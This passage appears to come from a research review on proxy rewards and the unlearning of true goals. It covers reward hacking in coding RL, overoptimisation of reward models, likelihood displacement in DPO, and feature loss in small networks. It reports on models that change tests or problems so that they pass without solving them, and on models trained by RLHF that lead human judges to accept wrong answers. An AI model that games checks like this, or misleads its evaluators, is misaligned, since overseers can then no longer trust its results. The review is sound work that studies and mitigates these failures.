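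The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes after the model's edits. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly. Khalifa and colleagues trained on the proxy plus a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for evaluation. They counted an output as reward hacking if it passed the test without solving the problem.

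They first trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters directly with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack the reward. The other six did not, and got better at the real task even though they had the same loophole throughout training.

The researchers then gave those six models preliminary training on example solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This common filtering method also keeps solutions that pass by cheating. About 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini wrote without being told to cheat.

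After this preliminary training, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked on 96.3% of problems when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85.0% with random sampling. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

Khalifa and colleagues call the displacement of correct solutions an "unlearning dynamic", but only some of their runs meet the definition used here. In the two models that hacked without preliminary training, the true reward levelled off when hacking began. It fell only in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B after they had seen the contaminated examples.

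The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its own shortcut, always changed the problem. We'd expect this if reinforcement learning mostly amplifies whichever shortcut the model already produces.

A further test of contamination gave three small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking generally began sooner with more contamination. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate near 80% at all three levels, as the competition model predicts, since a larger starting share of hacks only shortens the delay. In the other two models, the 5% runs levelled off lower, which the competition model doesn't predict. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% contamination, although it had reached about 60% with no examples at all. The correct solutions in the other 95% of the examples may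 have protected it by making honest attempts more reliable.

Qwen2.5-7B reached a true score of about 0.78 after training on clean examples, so in the contaminated run it must have been cheating on many problems that it could have learned to solve. A policy that solved what it could and cheated only on the rest would have passed every test without losing any true score, and this is roughly what o4-mini did.

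A model earns no more proxy reward by cheating only when its own answer is wrong than by cheating every time. If it could always tell when its answer was wrong, both strategies would earn the same reward, and which one it learned would depend on chance. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) simulates GRPO on equally correct strategies and finds that one takes over through this kind of random drift, after a median of about 4,700 steps at a batch size of 16. If the model sometimes mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, constant cheating earns more reward, so training steadily favors it.

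### What stopped the hacking in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues compared five remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model. Four kept the contaminated examples and changed the reinforcement learning, while the fifth removed the hacks from the examples beforehand. All five brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on the true score differed greatly.

| Remedy | Effect on the true score |
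|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to change the test | Settled near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to change the test | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting (permission to cheat in training, withdrawn afterwards) | Dropped early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing hacks from the examples before training | Reached about 78%, the highest |

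Under the strict instruction, the model stopped cheating but didn't solve the problems either. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have thought the remedy had worked.

The competition model explains why a penalty can work even when hacking still earns some reward. With a penalty of p, a hack earns 1 − p, and the shortcut's log-odds grow at (1 − p) − q. Hacking therefore declines once q exceeds 1 − p. The experiments used penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which give thresholds of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Since q could reach about 0.78, even the smallest penalty was probably just enough, and larger ones should have worked sooner. In practice, the larger penalties did suppress hacking better.

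The remedies also require different information. A penalty requires checking every output during training, though in this task a program can do that by looking for forbidden changes to the files. Filtering the examples requires the true answers, but only once and for a fixed set. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where possible and penalties otherwise. Unlike methods that restrict the direction of the gradient, both require someone who can recognise the shortcut.

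### Other cases of a falling true score

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competitive programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that also had three loopholes. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, but the true pass rate, measured with the complete tests, peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

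Outright hacking became common only in the final sixty steps. Before that, the model increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests but only partly solved the problem. Partial solutions can therefore displace correct ones before hacks displace both. In one sequence of checkpoints, the model first used an exploit that it mistook for a proper solution, then expressed doubt, and by step 140 wrote that the exploit did not solve the problem but would pass. Open hacking subsided when the researchers switched training to the true reward, but it quickly returned when they restored the proxy.

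In Verma's example of a reward that climbed while accuracy fell, mentioned earlier, the model was an agent that answered questions with a search engine. Its reward added scores for correctness and grounding (whether the retrieved text supported the answer) and subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. Average exact match, the share of held-out questions answered with exactly the right text, fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the training score rose to about 0.50. Verma regards the first 500 steps as real progress, so the later fall probably counts as unlearning.

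The agent had a shortcut in this case because it could earn the grounding points and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong. By step 1,000 it was making about one search per question and had a grounding score of about 88%. Some questions need several searches, and allowing four turns had earlier raised accuracy on them by about 15 points. Searching only once may well have caused part of the fall.

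To fix this, Verma multiplied the other four terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows as the answer improves. Verma reports that the hacking then stopped. As a side effect, the formula no longer penalizes wasteful searching when the answer is wrong.

The run also had a second, more abrupt collapse at step 1,302, when responses became extremely long. Such collapses can happen without any shortcut. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that mathematical accuracy dropped suddenly late in training across two model families and five training recipes that rewarded verified answers. Huang, Xu and Li argue that training concentrates on one way of reasoning until the model has too few methods left to handle varied problems. To blame a shortcut for a fall in accuracy, we therefore need to see the proxy stay high and find the shortcut in the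 outputs.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward checked the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. As the 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose, a much larger model, acting as judge, rated its answers steadily worse, with no initial improvement. By the end, the answers scored 0.98 points lower on average than the starting model's on a 10-point scale, and the judge classed 42.6% of them as reward hacking.

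In the competition model, the decline can begin at the first training step if the shortcut is already common, because h(1 − q) can then exceed the relative growth rate of q. Refusal is a shortcut of this kind, since these models already refuse questions when training begins.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether training had caused the failures or merely failed to remove old ones. Hacks were even more common among outputs that earned more reward than the starting model's than among outputs in general, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from hacking. A better reward, which also compared answers with a reference, made quality rise on average at every model size. Adding points for mentioning visual evidence made hacking slightly more common again, because the scorer only looked for keywords. A single model judged quality in all these comparisons, so the ratings may partly reflect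 its biases.

### Why many models keep improving

Six of the eight models in the first Countdown-Code experiment improved despite an open loophole, and EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to use reinforcement learning to make models hack. Under the competition model, a shortcut might fail to spread for several reasons.

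**The model may master the task first.** In the earlier table, honest attempts never succeed more than 90% of the time, so the shortcut always keeps an advantage. If q could approach 1 at the same rate and the shortcut started at 0.1%, its share would level off at about 3% and the true score would never fall. With a ceiling of 0.9, the same shortcut would become as common as the honest strategy after about 39 units. A small difference in the best achievable success rate can therefore determine whether a model keeps improving or collapses.

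**The shortcut may be unreliable.** If it works with probability s and honest attempts succeed with probability q, its log-odds grow at rate s − q, so the shortcut becomes less common whenever q is greater than s. A model that often makes mistakes when it tampers with a test gains less from tampering.

**A model may take the shortcut too rarely for training to reinforce it before the run ends.** Most of the Countdown-Code models rarely or never cheated before they saw examples of it, and a few examples were enough to change that for some. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% when 1.2% of the examples were hacks but reached about 80% when at least 5% were. Llama-3.1-8B might also start hacking if it saw a higher share, but Khalifa and colleagues tested higher shares only on smaller models. They suggest that differences in earlier training may explain its resistance. The forum post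 *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent hacking across a range of open models, but these had been prepared with prompts or specially written training documents, which probably made hacking more frequent from the start.

How often a model hacks before training doesn't by itself determine how soon hacking becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled outputs were hacks. Some models that hacked more often before training reached onset later than models that had hacked less. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's results, where the model and training method stayed the same and only the rewarded word changed.

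Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, that resembles the competition model. For each problem it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It learns from real runs how a reward for one output changes the probabilities of others, including outputs for different problems. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger one under eight training recipes it had not seen. The median error averaged 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. Its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual order.

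One of the eight recipes probably makes these errors look a little too small. It used a much lower learning rate, and both methods predicted the onset of hacking with zero error, most likely because hacking never became dominant before training ended. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%. The result also suggests that lowering the learning rate can be enough to keep a model from hacking within a given run.

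Harder tasks generally favour the shortcut because honest attempts fail more often. In the SimHack experiments, hacking started earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems at the end, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. Hacking also started earlier when more outputs were sampled per problem, probably because rare hacks became easier to find. A shortcut that occurs in 1% of outputs has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 outputs and a 47% chance in 64. Using the simulator, the researchers designed four orderings of the same problems that delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

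Prime Intellect found that tasks of moderate difficulty resisted hacking best and that very easy ones were vulnerable too. It added its bonus to the task reward, so a model that had mastered the task could still gain by including the hidden word. That gain is absent from the competition model, in which a shortcut has no advantage once honest attempts always succeed. Easy tasks should be safe when a hack and a correct solution earn the same single point.

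A more capable model may hack less because it solves more problems as intended, or more because it finds shortcuts more easily and carries them out more reliably. Under the simplest reward in the image study, hacking fell from 42.6% to 18.3% as the models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, although the largest still gave worse answers than before training in 54.9% of comparisons. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the two models that hacked most after the contaminated examples were among the largest. But size may not be the cause, because Countdown-Code updated all the parameters of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models and trained only a small set of added parameters for the larger ones.

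**Some models may not generalise a shortcut from one problem to others.** In the competition model, rewarding a hack on one problem makes hacking more likely on all of them. EleutherAI suspects that its Qwen3 models tended not to generalise in this way, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so readily after fine-tuning on examples. Qwen3 models did learn to hack in Countdown-Code and in the SimHack experiments, where every problem had the same loophole. A model that learns each of 26 types of exploit separately has to discover many rare shortcuts instead of one.

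## Reward models and preference training

Someone could in principle have listed the loopholes in the coding tasks beforehand. A learned reward model is harder to inspect, because its errors can lie anywhere among the answers that its training comparisons did not cover. Researchers have also measured the rise and fall of the true score most closely for learned reward models.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold scorer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the labels, and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning.

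One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the gold score for a single prompt can rise and fall as the number of samples grows. The clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

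### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The base policy has a score of zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the β in π_β. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how fast the gains shrink. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time.

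The gold score R peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a value of βd.

Suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 in a reinforcement-learning run. The peak is then at d = e² ≈ 7.4.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
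|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping a little late loses little of the gain. But the gain is gone by d = 20.1, after less than three times the training needed to reach the peak.

Best-of-n sampling is much less likely to lose all its gains. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. It would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples.

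Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several, so the formulas summarise the data without explaining it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near that point. They chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so even a modest fall in β can move the peak much further out. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves it from d = 7.4 to d = 20.1 and roughly doubles the best gold score, from 1.48 to 3.01.

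More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating data did not make up for the shortage. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy more.

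A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing a total distance d into k rounds gives a gold score of d(α − β log(d/k)), assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The best achievable score would then grow in proportion to k, though they expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds.

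In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the base policy was reliable, but policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so a better reward model does not always repair the damage done by a worse one.

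### How far to optimise with a given number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gold score depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simplified model, in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

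σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula reflects the KL divergence needed to select high rewards. The best of n normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and reliably picking it takes about log n nats of KL divergence. K nats therefore allow a gain of about σ√(2K).

The other term reflects how much can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the others, so the policy cannot do better than choose the best of those 2pM. The paper also constructs policies whose gains grow at the same rate as the bound, so the bound cannot be much too loose.

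Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt. The two limits are equal at a budget of about 8.7 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches at roughly 16,000 samples, and the gain is at most 4.2σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget rises to 11.0 nats, but the maximum gain rises by only 12%, to 4.7σ.

The paper recommends scaling K with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. Since p is hard to estimate for a real model, this rule is more useful for adjusting a budget when the amount of data changes than for setting one from scratch.

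The formula limits the achievable gain but does not predict a fall, because the bound only stops rising beyond log(1 + 2pM). True reward never falls in the construction the paper uses to show that the bound is nearly achievable. The proxy in that construction scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's true reward equals its proxy reward on average, and raising one raises the other. A fall therefore requires a reward model whose scores differ from these expected values. Independent noise alone does not cause a fall under the conditions described earlier.

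To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score on 128 new prompts, sampling 8,192 responses to each. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A similar curve fitted well with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones.

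These results are strong evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing gains, but weaker evidence that the gains follow √(log M) specifically. Plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation with the smallest proxy, and it accounted for slightly more than √(log M) did with noisy labels, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. All the experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the formula still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

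### Training on preferences without a reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the link between rewards and optimal policies. Let λ = 1/β be the weight of the KL penalty for which π_β is optimal. Rearranging the earlier formula for π_β gives

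r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant,

so every policy implies a reward function for which it would be optimal. DPO puts this implied reward into the usual loss for training reward models:

−log σ(λ [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]).

Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ is the same function as in that loss, not a standard deviation. The constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. This loss is now the proxy, and gradient descent can lower it on a stored set of comparisons without the model generating any text.

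Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, each with seven penalty weights. Their true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. As KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell.

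They also followed individual runs of the largest model. With weak penalties, most runs did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the decline came too early for memorisation to explain it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this rise and fall in performance as common across direct alignment algorithms.

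Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't single out one formula for it.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. One likely reason is that the policy also acts as the reward model, so a smaller network makes both worse. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, although correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

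Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implied reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of answers was clearly related to the win rate, so the loss was little help in finding the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues think this happens because the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the base policy gives A and B equal probability. The data contain two comparisons of A and B, and each answer is preferred once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. It is therefore just as low when C, which is in no comparison, has nearly all the probability and A and B split the rest equally as when A and B have 50% each. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

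The KL penalty should discourage such shifts, but in DPO it is only implicit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around the base policy and find a term that penalises the squared difference between the log-ratios of the two answers. If the answers come from the current policy, the gradient of this term matches that of a true KL penalty. Offline training uses answers from the base policy, so the match gets worse as the current policy moves away from it. The term can then lower the probability of both answers in a pair, which raises the probability of answers outside the data. In an example with four possible actions, the term's gradient could point away from that of the true penalty.

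This would help explain why training on stored answers (offline) tends to do more harm than training on fresh ones (online). Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both methods overoptimised, but performance fell more with offline training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the data convincingly explained the difference.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall even while the model becomes less likely to give the preferred answer, because it depends only on the margin between the two log-probabilities. Suppose training changes them as follows:

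| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −2.0 (13.5%) | −3.0 (5.0%) |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −2.5 (8.2%) | −6.0 (0.2%) |
| Margin | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Probability of all other answers | 78.3% | 94.8% |

With λ = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08. The model gives the preferred answer less than half as often as before, although judged by the loss it has learned the preference well.

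Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The drop is harmless if the probability moves to answers that mean the same as the preferred one, but the probability can also move to answers that mean the opposite.

In experiments with a single training prompt and one-word answers, preference training made the preferred answer less likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

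A language model has a vector for each word, and a word's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a preference pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word's meaning.

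For example, suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", where a negative first entry stands for disagreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). Adding this difference to the internal state changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, the probability of "No" falls from the first step.

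The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They sampled two responses to each request and marked refusals as preferable. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and these pairs taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on new requests.

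Refusing was the only aim of this training, so the true score clearly got worse. Earlier training had presumably taught the models to refuse, but the measurements were taken only at the start and end of DPO, so they do not show a rise and then a fall within one run. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that pattern for likelihood. In its example, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected answer fell throughout.

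However, a model's answers can improve while the preferred answers become less likely. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the win rate rose at first as this happened, and declined only later. They point out that developers usually fine-tune the base policy on the preferred answers before DPO, so almost any later change to the policy will make those answers less likely on average. A developer who stopped training at the first drop in likelihood would probably stop too soon.

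Researchers have not yet settled how to prevent displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers to zero and looks for losses that avoid it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still called displacement a critical issue for direct alignment methods.

### Human judges

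Most of the true scores in these experiments come from other models. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out another source of error, the difference between the labels and what people want. For instance, labellers may choose answers that only appear to be right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this difference on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, and the proxy reward was whether they passed the two easiest tests. People judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, with 3 minutes per question and 10 per program. The researchers tried two reward models for the question task.

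| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in all three cases, so none of them counts as unlearning, which requires a decline as defined here. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

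The question task may also have given the model little to learn. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

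When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, accuracy fell somewhat as the proxy reward rose. But in the original experiment, accuracy was only about 52% before training and 50% after, on two-choice questions where guessing would score 50%, so the model had almost nothing to unlearn. When they switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

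They did not repeat the human evaluations, so their results don't show whether the repaired model would still mislead people. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common in practice and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates judges who lack time to read it. This is true of some human supervision, but the experiment is still weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give the model enough information to answer.

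The programming result is more convincing. The code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The programs may also have got worse despite the plateau, because a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the programs from before and after training were both wrong, but the share of the full tests passed fell from 58.3% to 26.8%. The later program still passed every test that the human judge wrote, whereas the earlier one failed the first.

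## What is lost inside the network, and whether it can be recovered

When a model starts writing worse programs, it may have lost the ability to write better ones, or it may still have that ability but not use it. The true score is the same in both cases, so researchers have to study what training does to the network itself to tell them apart. They have done this most completely for networks small enough to describe with a few equations.

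### A feature that fades although the labels are correct

*Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses a two-layer network. The labels depend on the input only through one direction, so the network has to find that direction and learn how the label varies along it. Each neuron in the first layer applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to a weighted sum of the input. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and averages the results. The neurons start with random first-layer weights and equal second-layer weights.

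When the network is very wide, two numbers describe its state. R is the alignment of the first layer with the true direction, which is 0 at the start and 1 when every neuron points exactly along it. The other number, a, is the second-layer weight that all the neurons share. Gradient descent changes them as follows, where τ is training time:

dR/dτ = ½ a (1 − R²) (2S′(R) − a T′(R))

da/dτ = S(R) − a T(R)

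S and T come from writing the true curve and the activation function as sums of standard polynomials of increasing order, with coefficients bₖ and cₖ respectively. S(R) = Σ k! bₖcₖRᵏ measures how well the network's curve matches the true one, and T(R) = Σ k! cₖ²R²ᵏ measures the size of the network's output.

At R = 0 both S and T are zero, so a stays still at first while R rises quickly. R stops rising when 2S′(R) = a T′(R). The pairs of R and a that satisfy this equation form a curve, part of what Imai and colleagues call the critical manifold. From then on a changes slowly, and R follows it along the curve. Depending on the starting point, R can settle at a stable value above zero or fall all the way back to zero while a grows without limit.

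R can return to zero because of how it combines with a. In a very wide network, the polynomial of order k appears in the output with weight a cₖRᵏ, so the straight-line part has weight a c₁R and the simplest curved part has weight a c₂R². If the activation function bends the wrong way for the task, the network can keep the straight line and remove the unwanted curvature by making R smaller and a larger. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, for example, R = 0.1 and a = 10 give weights of 1 and 0.1, while R = 0.01 and a = 100 give 1 and 0.01.

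Suppose the activation function has coefficients 1, 1, 1 and the true curve has coefficients 1, −1, 1. The table shows a network that starts with a = 8. The loss is half the expected squared error on new data, excluding the noise.

| Stage | R | a | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8 | 4.50 |
| After the fast rise | 0.09 | 8 | 4.14 |
| Later | 0.05 | 17 | 4.09 |
| Much later | 0.01 | 96 | 4.02 |
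| Limit | 0 | infinite | 4.00 |

The rise takes about 0.05 units of training time, but R then takes more than a thousand units to halve. A network that starts with a = 1 does much better. Its alignment climbs to 1, and its loss ends at 3.11. In this example, the network loses the feature if a starts above about 3.9 and keeps it otherwise.

Imai and colleagues prove that R returns to zero under two conditions. The first is a mismatch in curvature, which roughly means that the activation function has a low-order curved term that the true curve lacks or has with the opposite sign. The second is that a starts in a range from which the drift leads towards zero, which in practice means that a starts large enough. R then decays as a power of training time. In the example, R is eventually proportional to τ^(−1/3), so halving it requires multiplying the training time by eight.

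The proof assumes that the fast and slow changes are perfectly separated. Imai and colleagues also trained networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons for up to 10,000 steps, and the alignment again decayed gradually while the second-layer weights grew.

The training signal in this setting is correct apart from random noise. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise anything. A network can therefore lose a feature even without a misspecified proxy.

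However, the network does not unlearn its true goal in the sense used here, because neither equation ever raises its loss on new data. The network gets slightly better throughout, but it ends up with a worse solution than it could have found from a smaller starting weight.

Whether the network appears to have lost the feature depends on whether one examines its individual neurons or its output. The neurons end up almost unrelated to the true direction, but the linear part of the output survives and depends on the input only through that direction, so the direction can still be recovered from the output.

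### Losing a feature while fitting noise

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, had earlier found a similar loss of alignment in a setting where performance on new data does get worse. They studied nearly the same network, but trained it repeatedly on one fixed set of noisy examples. If the second-layer weights start small, training goes through three stages in a network with m neurons:

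- At first the network learns the true direction, and its errors on training data and new data fall together. The length of this stage does not depend on m.
- For a long time after that, training error falls slowly and error on new data stays roughly constant.
- After a time of about m, the network begins to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero, error on new data rises, and the alignment shrinks to about 1/√m.

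This meets the definition of unlearning, with error on the fixed noisy sample as the proxy. A network of this kind can reproduce the noise only if its second-layer weights grow to about √m, and the alignment disappears as they grow. By the end, the network predicts no better than a kernel method, which uses fixed features and never learns the direction.

The last stage starts at a time proportional to m, so larger networks begin to overfit later, provided the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage. Networks whose second-layer weights start at about √m skip some or all of the feature learning, so large starting weights are harmful here too.

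Most of these results come from an approximate method from statistical physics. Its predictions matched simulations of real networks well, but Montanari and Urbani prove only some of the results, including that overfitting cannot begin before a time of about m^(1/4).

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

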